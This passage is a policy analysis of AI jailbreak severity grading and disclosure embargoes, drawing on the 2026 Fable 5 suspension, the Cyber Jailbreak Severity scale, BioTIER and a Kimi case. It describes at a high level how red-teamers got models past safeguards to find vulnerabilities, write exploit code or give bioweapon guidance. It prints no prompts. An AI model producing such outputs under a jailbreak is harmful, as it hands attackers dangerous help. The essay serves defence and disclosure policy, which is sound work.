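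Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's own staff, the US and British governments and several private organizations together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Then researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

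Accounts differ on how the finding reached the government. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said that Amazon called administration officials on the night of June 11 to share its report. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026), Amazon engineers gave the report to the Commerce Department on June 12. The Hacker News cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. These accounts could all be true if Amazon contacted several offices over two days. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

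On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, an official told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Axios describes it as a White House letter, but *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) cites a US official who said the Commerce Department had sent it.

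The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

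Over the next two weeks, Anthropic went through the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the reported behavior. The company says the classifier stops the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI, the government's AI testing center, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, in what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called a "fragile truce".

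### Conflicting accounts of the danger

Anthropic argued from the start that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new. In its June 12 statement, it said the technique had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. On June 30 it added that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

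This is good evidence that the finding was less alarming than the government's response implied, but it has gaps. The June 12 statement described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 list exploit development among the high-risk activities its filters should block. The company also did not say how many attempts the other models needed or how much guidance they received. A model finds a flaw much more easily when someone has pointed it to the right code.

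Officials published no technical case for the order. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, wrote on X that a trusted partner had come forward with a jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. These claims are hard to reconcile with the Anthropic source's account of a demand without details. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Amazon had given Anthropic the full report, and time to respond, before it called officials.

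Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders ask, and the model had answered as intended. She also argued that nobody could remove the model's ability to answer such questions without making it worse at fixing bugs. The new classifier's extra false alarms are consistent with her argument. Anthropic had chosen her and sent her the report, though she has said the company is not paying her (Willison, 2026).

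Part of the disagreement was about what to grade. Anthropic graded the answers Amazon had obtained, while officials seem to have been more worried about what else the model could do if its safeguards failed. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. On that view, a bypass three days after launch was worrying even if the first answers were harmless, since the next bypass might produce harmful ones.

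Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so a rule requiring the withdrawal of any model with one would halt nearly all new releases. Its premise has theoretical support. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. If some jailbreaks will always exist, developers and governments need a way to tell serious ones from trivial ones.

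But better grading might not have prevented the shutdown. Semafor reported that officials acted because they feared a group linked to China had gained access to the model. If so, the severity of Amazon's technique was only one of the government's concerns.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The idea comes from CVSS, the scoring system for software vulnerabilities. A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

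| Axis | What the grader asks | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Help that widely available tools already give | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and tasks |
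| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | A technique that is already public |

Capability gain involves expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization involves skill at getting a language model to comply. Output that mixes good answers with many bad ones scores lower on capability gain because the attacker still needs an expert to tell them apart.

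The grader starts with capability gain, which runs from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, the grader stops and rates the finding CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, from CJS-1 (low) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

A grader can raise that result but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: an output dangerous enough to require a response by itself, a jailbreak that nobody can block soon, and other open findings that make the risk much worse in combination with this one. The draft is unclear about whether a grader can raise a finding that stopped at zero. That could matter for combinations, since a bypass that is useless alone might complete another one.

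The examples in Anthropic's draft cover the full range of ratings. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behavior across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4. Getting the model to produce a standard tutorial example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, rates CJS-0.

Between those extremes, adding the scores can give two very different jailbreaks the same starting level. A jailbreak that provides expert-level help scores 4 for capability gain, so its total is 4 if it scores 0 on everything else. If the other axes also use whole points, a jailbreak that scores 1 on every axis, including capability gain, reaches the same total. The first could be far more dangerous in expert hands, so the grader would have to notice the problem and raise its level.

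The floor also offers less protection against a lenient developer than it seems to. It stops the company from lowering the level after the calculation, but the company still chooses the four scores used in it. The most important is whether capability gain is 0 or 1, because a zero makes the other three axes irrelevant. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the Amazon finding that shut down Anthropic's model would probably have scored zero, and so hardly counted, on the scale Anthropic was proposing. The scale may still be a good one, but somebody other than Anthropic should check the capability gain score.

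### Log4Shell before and after everyone knew

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a logging component that many programs used. In each version of the example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw.

Two versions are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell then. The jailbreak gives an attacker something unavailable elsewhere, so capability gain is above zero and the grader continues to the other axes. If the technique can find only this one flaw, it scores 0 for breadth, which limits the total. But the grader could then raise the level, because Anthropic allows this for a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software.

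In the third version, someone uses the same kind of jailbreak on a present-day model. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so capability gain is 0. Scoring ends there, at CJS-0, before the grader considers how broad, easy or public the technique is. The model behaves in essentially the same way in all three versions, and only the tools available to everyone else change.

### Severity falls as other models improve

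Log4Shell became less useful to attackers partly because defenders patched their systems and installed scanners. On this scale, though, a jailbreak can also become less severe because attackers have acquired better tools. Suppose Fable 5 can find a type of flaw that no other public model can, and a jailbreak unlocks that ability. Six months later, a competitor releases a model that finds the same flaws for anyone who asks. The jailbreak's capability gain drops to zero, even though more people can now attack.

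It is reasonable for a developer deciding what to fix first to ask whether attackers could get the same help from another model, because blocking the jailbreak would achieve little if they could. Anthropic uses the same test to set Fable 5's filters, which aim to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to allow much of the rest because defenders need it. A government deciding whether to withdraw a single company's model should ask the same question.

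A purely relative score is the wrong measure of how much danger the public faces. A hospital needs to know that attackers can now find flaws in its software, whichever model they use. A relative score could also let each developer excuse its own weak safeguards by pointing to another's, and the least careful company would then set the baseline for all of them.

Other scales avoid this by grading the output itself. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of models' cyber abilities, uses four levels based on what a piece of code enables and how much work remains before it can do unauthorized damage. Code that only crashes a program and would need major new research to become an attack ranks below code that gives an attacker a dangerous foothold but needs further engineering. The difficulty of producing the code doesn't affect its level. An outside expert could have applied these levels to the exploit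 demonstration in Amazon's report without first determining what GPT-5.5 could do.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* goes in the opposite direction from CJS. Its formula gives a higher score when a jailbreak works on more companies' models:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility + 0.3 × danger)

Flexibility is how widely a jailbreak works across different subjects, and danger is how dangerous the resulting answers are. Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. A jailbreak that draws out the most dangerous kind of answer but works on only one subject scores 1 for danger and 0 for flexibility. Its overall score is 3.8 if it affects one in five vendors and one in five models, and 7 if it affects all of them.

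0DIN's scale counts how many models share a weakness, which would help a coordinator work out how many companies to warn. CJS measures what an attacker gains from one jailbreak compared with existing tools, so it is more useful to the company that has to fix that jailbreak. A jailbreak that works on every leading model could therefore reasonably score high with 0DIN and low with Anthropic.

A grader could score what the output enables separately from how much it adds to existing tools. The second score should come with a date and a list of the models used for comparison, so that others can repeat the test and nobody mistakes an old score for a current one.

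### A lower score for keeping quiet

The discoverability score creates a different problem, because a technique scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score if the reporter posts it online.

This reflects the immediate risk, since criminals are less likely to have a secret jailbreak. But Anthropic wants to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. A finder who follows the usual rules of coordinated disclosure could therefore get a slower fix than one who goes public, and the delay would give the jailbreak more time to leak. If a developer based its rewards on the same scale, the finder who followed the rules would also earn less. The Fable 5 cyber program pays nothing, so this last problem is hypothetical for now.

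One person's silence doesn't stop others from finding the same technique. Anthropic shortened its deadlines for ordinary software flaws for this reason, so it would be inconsistent to treat a jailbreak as safe because its first finder is discreet. The rule also depends on whether the company trusts the reporter, and the company may know little about a first-time reporter.

One remedy would be to score each confidential finding twice, first as it stands and then as if it had become public. The developer could use the first score to decide whether to take emergency action, such as restricting the model. The second score could determine the repair deadline and any reward. This would remove the advantage reporters gain by going public and prepare the developer for a leak.

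### Why biology needs a different scale

Anthropic designed CJS for cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend the work to other catastrophic risks, but several of CJS's assumptions fit biological weapons poorly.

Breadth is one factor in how serious a jailbreak is. A hacker with a technique that works on many systems can repeat an attack at scale, so a broad jailbreak is usually worse than a narrow one. Breadth matters in biology too, which is why Anthropic's bounty pays most for universal jailbreaks. But someone with training in biology may be stuck on only one step, and a single correct answer about that step could do more harm than many answers on subjects the person already understands.

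CJS could handle such a case by raising the level for one exceptionally dangerous output. This might happen occasionally in cybersecurity. If it happened with most serious biology findings, their grades would depend mainly on this discretionary step, and the sum would add little except an appearance of precision.

Capability gain is also much harder to measure in biology. Anthropic could check its claims about Fable 5 by giving other models the same code, but nobody can safely follow an answer about a biological weapon to test whether it works. Studies of ordinary laboratory tasks are safer, but slow and hard to interpret. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work relevant to virology. The trial found no statistically significant benefit overall, but so many people in both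 groups failed to finish the work that a real effect would have been hard to detect. There were also signs that the models helped with individual steps.

A grader who read that trial as proof of zero capability gain would have to stop scoring and classify the jailbreak as informational. For biology, it would be safer to stop only when there is positive evidence that an answer adds nothing, such as an expert's confirmation that the same help is readily available elsewhere. When the evidence is unclear, the grader should keep scoring.

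Even "available elsewhere" is less reassuring for biology than for software, since a biological method that has become public may have no equivalent of a patch. The ease-of-weaponization axis would need changing too, because it measures how much prompting skill an attacker needs, and making a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

### BioTIER's three risk sets

BioTIER, from the nonprofit SecureBio, tests which biology questions a model refuses. It doesn't grade jailbreaks, but it addresses an earlier problem, since experts have to agree on which answers are dangerous before anyone can say how serious one is. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions, and each question needed consensus approval after three rounds of review.

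| Risk set | Questions | What it covers | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A very narrow range of topics with the highest potential for misuse | No general users; access for specially vetted biosecurity researchers |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Legitimate research with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, and general or well-known information about risky subjects | Everyone |

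The third set is included because a model could pass a test that only measured refusals by refusing everything. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports large differences in what current models refuse, and finds that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless questions.

The sets could supply the part of a biology scale that CJS lacks. A grader would first identify the set that the most dangerous answer belongs to. One accurate answer from the Catastrophe Avoidance set would then outrank fifty answers that any student could have found without a jailbreak. Graders could use breadth and ease of use to rank findings within the same set. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a similar suggestion, naming BioTIER as a standard that developers' severity rubrics could draw on.

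This would also stop the least careful developer from setting the baseline. Marshall and colleagues note that some models freely provide high-risk information. If severity were judged only relative to other models, getting the same information out of a well-protected model would count as less severe. A question stays in the BioTIER set regardless of whether other models will answer it. Marshall and colleagues want developers to adopt consistent boundaries partly because a malicious user could otherwise assemble dangerous help from several models that refuse different things.

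BioTIER would need additions before it could serve as a severity scale. Its sets classify questions by subject, but a model may answer a dangerous question wrongly or too vaguely to be useful, so specialists would have to judge the answer's accuracy and detail. They would also have to grade findings within the top set, since its 249 questions are unlikely to be equally dangerous. Specialists should revisit the sets as science changes, on a published schedule, so that a developer can't simply ask for an inconvenient topic to be moved.

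A public biology rubric can't be as detailed as a cyber one, because a full list of the most dangerous questions would be a hazard. The publisher could release the definitions of each severity level and keep the detailed examples for vetted graders. SecureBio already uses BioTIER's refusal questions to help decide what to remove from its reports, so a finding covered by those questions could receive restricted handling as well as a high severity grade.

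### Developers grading their own models

Developers currently grade the severity of most jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers often use rubrics that outsiders can't see. One company might give its highest severity rating to a finding that another considers minor. Companies also like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate the severity of a successful attack.

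They cite the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 safety index as evidence that outsiders have too little influence. The institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a grade that indicates "little external input". Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The grades cover each company's whole approach to assessing risk, so they only indirectly support the claim that companies understate jailbreaks.

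Letting the developer make the first judgment still has practical advantages. It can reproduce the attack immediately and see how its filters responded. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it could check those records to see whether anyone else had already used a technique. An outside panel would need days to get the same information, if the company agreed to share it. The panel would also struggle with the volume if every minor jailbreak came to it first.

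Anthropic's draft partly addresses the complaint, because anyone can now see how the company thinks cyber jailbreaks should be graded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft. Resilient Cyber considers the four axes a solid foundation but doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades. It also points out that the axes don't account for where a model is running. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less worrying than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems.

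No developer could include all of those circumstances in one score, since its customers use the model in so many ways. A developer could publish a general score and leave customers to adjust it for their own systems. Resilient Cyber expects that most customers wouldn't bother, judging by how they have treated software scores.

### Government graders

Governments have information that developers lack. Intelligence agencies may know that a hostile group is looking for a particular capability or already has access to a model. CAISI can test several companies' models and has no product of its own to sell. A government can also order a company to act if the company won't do so voluntarily.

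The Fable 5 order illustrates the problem with leaving the whole judgment to officials. According to Anthropic, they imposed a worldwide shutdown without giving written evidence or naming the standard they had applied. They were also in a wider dispute with the company. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to limit military uses of its models, and Anthropic had sued twice. Officials may have acted purely on security grounds, but outsiders could not tell because no reasons were published.

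Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and it wants a law that sets out a transparent process for doing so, based on technical facts. It has also promised to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for independent testing, and join the software clearinghouse created by the June 2026 order. These promises would give officials better information, but they don't set a standard for which findings would justify a shutdown.

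With a published threshold, both sides would have had to be more specific in June. Officials would have had to say whether they were judging Amazon's technique, the model's underlying abilities or intelligence about who was using it. They could have identified the kind of evidence they relied on without revealing their sources. Anthropic would have known whether its comparison with other models was relevant.

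### Independent panels and appeals

An independent panel would be more credible than either side if it could get the evidence and work quickly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives some reason to think outsiders can grade answers consistently. Its testers compared eight open-weight systems across eleven types of hazard, with and without jailbreaks. A group of language models graded whether the answers legitimized or enabled harm, and the testers calibrated those grades against human judgments. They withheld operational details that could help attackers. But the benchmark compares whole systems using single prompts, and judging one urgent report about a closed model, perhaps involving a long conversation, would require more access and more human expertise.

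Existing standards groups could also maintain the scale. Resilient Cyber favors OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, and Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project. The other founders include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The companies would still be involved, but none of them could rewrite the scale alone after an embarrassing finding.

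Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an arrangement that needs no new institution. Each developer would publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to tell whether a jailbreak counted as severe. A finder who disagreed with the developer's grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to publish how often it did so. A developer that repeatedly downgraded findings would then damage its reputation.

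This is the best available starting point, since the developer can respond immediately but still has to answer to somebody else. It would work better if the finder received the score on each axis and the comparison models, because a finder who is told only "low" has little basis for an appeal. When a possible high-severity case is under appeal, the developer should block the reported technique before debating the grade. The finder should also have some say in choosing the expert, or the developer could keep picking a sympathetic one.

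Appeals should be able to lower a grade as well as raise it. Anthropic's floor rule stops a developer from quietly reducing a score, but an independent expert might find that the original grader made a mistake, such as overlooking a public tool that does the same thing. A developer could appeal a government's grade in the same way. If officials had already ordered an emergency restriction, the expert would need to answer within days, because a full review after 19 days would have come too late to affect the Fable 5 suspension.

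Anthropic's draft contains no test of whether different people would give the same jailbreak the same score. Its partners could run one before companies or governments base deadlines and shutdowns on the scores. They could give 30 old jailbreak reports to developers, government testers and independent specialists, who would grade them without seeing one another's scores. If developers consistently graded their own models more leniently than the others did, the appeals process would need more power. If all three groups disagreed among themselves, the scale would need clearer definitions before anyone relied on it.

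## How long to keep a finding secret when a fix is slow or impossible

A developer can use a severity grade to decide how quickly to act, but the grade isn't enough to determine how long the finder should stay silent. An embargo protects people when a fix is on its way and nobody else is likely to find the flaw before it arrives. Deadlines of 30 to 90 days suit ordinary software flaws fairly well because those flaws have usually met both conditions, but many AI findings fail to meet one or both.

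### The chance that someone else finds it first

Suppose that on every day of an embargo somebody else has the same small chance of finding the flaw, at a rate *r* per day. The chance that the secret survives shrinks by the same proportion each day, so after *T* days it is e^(−*rT*). The chance that at least one other person has found the flaw is therefore 1 − e^(−*rT*). The rates in this table are illustrative, not measurements:

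| Rediscovery rate per day | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3% | 6% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 26% | 45% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 95% | Over 99% |

At a rate of 0.01, a 60-day embargo is slightly more likely to hold than to fail, and a 180-day embargo will probably fail.

The shorter embargo can still be worthwhile. If the fix arrives on day 60, an attacker who finds the flaw on day 59 has only a day to use it. In the worst case, where every other finder is an attacker, attackers have the flaw for an average of *T* − (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r* days before the fix, where *T* is the length of the embargo in days and *r* is the daily rate of rediscovery. At a rate of 0.01, that is about 15 days for a 60-day embargo and 97 days for a 180-day one, so tripling the wait increases the exposure more than sixfold. Publishing everything on the first day would expose users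 to every attacker for the full 60 days.

If no fix ever comes, the chance that someone else finds the flaw keeps rising toward 100 percent. Secrecy then only delays attackers' learning of it, and the delay helps only if somebody prepares in the meantime.

The rate of rediscovery also changes during an embargo. People start looking for a flaw when they hear a rumor that it exists. If a hint on day 30 tripled a daily rate of 0.01, the chance of rediscovery by day 60 would rise from 45 to 70 percent. Better AI models also raise the rate. Someone else may have known about the flaw before the person who reported it, in which case the embargo began too late.

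Studies of ordinary software done before today's AI tools existed found much lower rates. In 2017 researchers at RAND, a US think tank, estimated that other people publicly disclosed about 5.7 percent of a private stockpile of secret flaws each year. In the same year Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put yearly rediscovery at 15 to 20 percent, based on flaws reported to vendors. If those rates were constant, the chance of rediscovery in 60 days would be about 1 to 4 percent. Neither estimate could include criminals who found a flaw and kept quiet. The figures are also a poor guide to jailbreaks, which people can look for without knowing how to program.

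### Sparse and dense flaws

Security researchers have long argued about whether the flaws in a piece of software are sparse or dense. Schneier posed the question in 2014, and Dan Geer, another security specialist, took it up that year when he proposed that the US government buy flaws and publish them. If flaws are sparse, each repair removes a meaningful share of the flaws attackers could use, and buying up the rest might be feasible, whereas if they are dense, attackers can use another one. Eric Rescorla had examined vulnerability records a decade earlier and found little evidence that finding and fixing flaws was using up the supply.

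When a system has many flaws, two people searching separately will seldom find the same one, so any particular flaw may stay secret for a long time. But keeping it secret also achieves less, because anyone else who searches will probably find a different flaw.

At least some models appear to have many jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Suppose a model has 200 universal jailbreaks, and attackers find each one independently at a rate of 0.0005 per day. Within 60 days, they have a 3 percent chance of finding a particular jailbreak, but an over 99 percent chance of finding at least one of the 200. That second chance is still over 99 percent if the developer blocks the one that a finder reported.

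If a model has many jailbreaks, keeping one secret for a long time mostly hides how weak the safeguards are. The finder should still withhold the prompt, because publishing it would give a working method to people who lack the patience or skill to find one. But the finder has little reason to delay a general warning for months while the developer fixes the jailbreaks one at a time.

Secrecy is more useful when a model is well defended. Testers found a single high-risk jailbreak in Anthropic's newest filters. If very few others exist, keeping it secret protects people until Anthropic fixes it, and the fix removes much of the danger.

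The example's assumption that jailbreaks are independent is also too pessimistic, because many jailbreaks are variations on one technique. A model with 200 jailbreaks in five families may be much easier to repair than one with 200 unrelated jailbreaks.

A coordinator could estimate how many jailbreaks a model has with a method biologists use to count fish. If one team finds 20 jailbreaks, a second team finds 15, and three appear in both sets, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 3, or 100. This will usually be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. The method also requires a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. Even a rough estimate would help in choosing the length of an embargo. An individual finder can't make one alone, because it requires two sets of findings.

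### What a delay can achieve

The value of waiting depends on who can act during the embargo and what they can change.

| Finding | What a delay makes possible | Main cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | The developer updates its filters for all users at once | Attackers find the same jailbreak or a similar one |
| Flaw in an open-weight model | Hosting companies add filters, and the developer corrects its next release | More people download copies that nobody can recall |
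| Dangerous capability with no patch | Health agencies, DNA sellers and others prepare | Other developers' models reach the same ability |
| Weakness in outside infrastructure | Operators replace the affected part, often over years | Attackers may use it unnoticed, and operators who know nothing have no reason to hurry |

Hosted models are the easiest case. Anthropic says it can often adjust its filters within ten days, and if the chance of rediscovery is 1 percent per day, the chance over that period is about 10 percent. Transluce's 60-day limit leaves plenty of time to test such a fix and look for variations of the attack. A jailbreak that affects several companies is harder to handle. If one company repairs its model much faster than another, the finder has to choose between publishing while the slower company's users are still exposed and waiting for that company to finish. Giving all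 the companies the same disclosure deadline, and then leaving the prompt out of the announcement, would largely avoid both problems.

### Mindgard and the Kimi models

On September 29, 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had jailbroken Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The models gave guidance on biological weapons and killing people despite their safety filters, according to *Kimi aggirato con il jailbreaking, Moonshot apre una verifica sui modelli AI* (Bianchi, 2026). Outlets in other countries soon carried the story, including in Bangladesh, where it ran as *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026).

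Moonshot opened an internal review after the tests, but it is unclear when Mindgard told the company. Moonshot may have had weeks to respond before the story appeared, or it may have learned of the jailbreak from journalists. The case is therefore no evidence for or against any particular embargo length.

The publication date matters most for people using Moonshot's own service, where the company could have added a filter before the news came out. It matters less for downloaded copies, which Moonshot cannot repair. 송 (2026) stressed in *중국 문샷AI 키미, 탈옥에 뚫려 생물무기·암살법 내놨다…오픈웨이트라 막기 더 어렵다* that Kimi's open weights make this kind of misuse harder to stop.

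Waiting to disclose a flaw in an open-weight model can make the problem worse. If 1,000 people a day download the model, a 60-day embargo adds 60,000 copies that will never receive a correction. People with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which makes any one jailbreak less important than the information the model can provide.

A short, fixed embargo still makes sense. Two or three weeks would give hosting companies time to add filters and the developer time to decide whether to withdraw the download. The finder could then announce the problem in general terms. The dangerous answers should stay private for good, because some copies will always be unsafe.

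Telling the developer about a flaw is far more useful before the weights are public, because the developer can still delay the release, retrain the model or offer it only as a hosted service. Evaluators with early access should therefore agree with the developer on a date before the planned release by which it must respond to their findings. A 60-day embargo that starts with the first report could end after the model is released.

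### Capabilities with no patch

When a dangerous capability can't be patched, the repairs that matter are to the defenses against its misuse. For example, DNA sellers strengthened their screening after researchers found that AI-designed proteins could evade it. If the people who maintain those defenses have been told about the finding, an embargo should last as long as they need to make the repairs.

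The rediscovery formula is less reliable here. A new jailbreak might turn up on any day, but the next model with a given capability takes months to train, so the risk starts low and then climbs steeply. In the bioweapon scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, similar tools spread after 6 to 12 months, so defenders could plan to be ready in six. If better screening takes four months to install, the warning has to reach DNA companies within two.

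The existence of a dangerous capability and its details can be disclosed at different times. Anthropic could announce its concerns about Claude Opus 4 and weapons without publishing any dangerous answers, since the model was behind safeguards. If the same announcement were about an unprotected open-weight model, attackers would learn which model to download, so defenders should have more time to prepare before it is made public.

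### A weakness that AI found in the internet's cryptography

The largest test so far of a long embargo concerns a flaw that AI found, but not in an AI system. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company's researchers had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods used to secure the internet, while testing models that were not yet public. The weaknesses come from the mathematics of those methods, so they were there from the start.

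The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did say that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

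Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. The difference in treatment is reasonable, because cryptographers learn from published attacks and neither of these affected any system in production, so nobody's data was at risk.

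When a weakness affects live systems, every operator has to move to different algorithms, so nobody can fix it with one quiet patch. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own deadline for this forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Many organizations will take longer, and they will not start early unless somebody gives them a reason.

Delay also does damage that a later fix cannot undo. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA release warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. A message recorded today stays vulnerable even if its sender adopts better encryption next year. Withholding the decryption method keeps eavesdroppers from reading the messages now, but they will record more vulnerable messages if senders aren't told they need to switch encryption.

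### How the secret leaked

Rumors spread before any official warning. In November Anthropic shared other work, a theoretical attack on the lattice mathematics behind post-quantum encryption, with researchers at a closed-door meeting at MIT, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026). Late that month an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, linked to a statement that did not exist yet on the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break and communicate with those affected.

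When the group launched, no public evidence had confirmed a practical break, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026). Its page with a "forthcoming statement" invited speculation without giving people anything they could act on. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said he was hearing that an AI lab might have cracked RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, and that Germany's cybersecurity agency announced it was examining the claim.

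A leak from OpenAI added to the alarm. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a November 30 report in *The Information* that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The report also listed the areas of mathematics he considered sensitive.

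On December 2 the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and mentioned discoveries disclosed by AI companies. It did not name the weak algorithm. Within hours, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded that the algorithm was probably 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the world's web traffic.

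Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred details of the attack from the NSA's protective advice. The attack probably worked on ordinary computers, since the news came from AI companies and the NSA mentioned no advance in quantum computers. The agency told operators to look for systems using any elliptic curves except two larger ones. It did not list RSA as a concern, and it accepted RSA and one of the larger curves as stopgaps. It also allowed a widely available hybrid of old and new encryption that it had previously discouraged, which suggested that it was in a hurry.

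The absence of P-256, the best-known 256-bit curve, from the new advice was weak evidence, because it could have reflected old policy. int08h cites Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer, who pointed out that the NSA had dropped the curve from its approved list a decade earlier. But on December 3 Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of being weaker than it should be. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, writes that on December 7 the *New York Times* also reported a major vulnerability in elliptic-curve cryptography.

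So the embargo kept the method secret but not the subject of the finding. That was probably unavoidable once officials gave specific advice, because instructions precise enough to follow also show where the weakness is. Vaguer advice would have hidden the target better, but it would have led operators to replace systems that were fine. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, gave vaguer advice of this kind. He said that he had been briefed but could not give details, and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

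### Mixed messages

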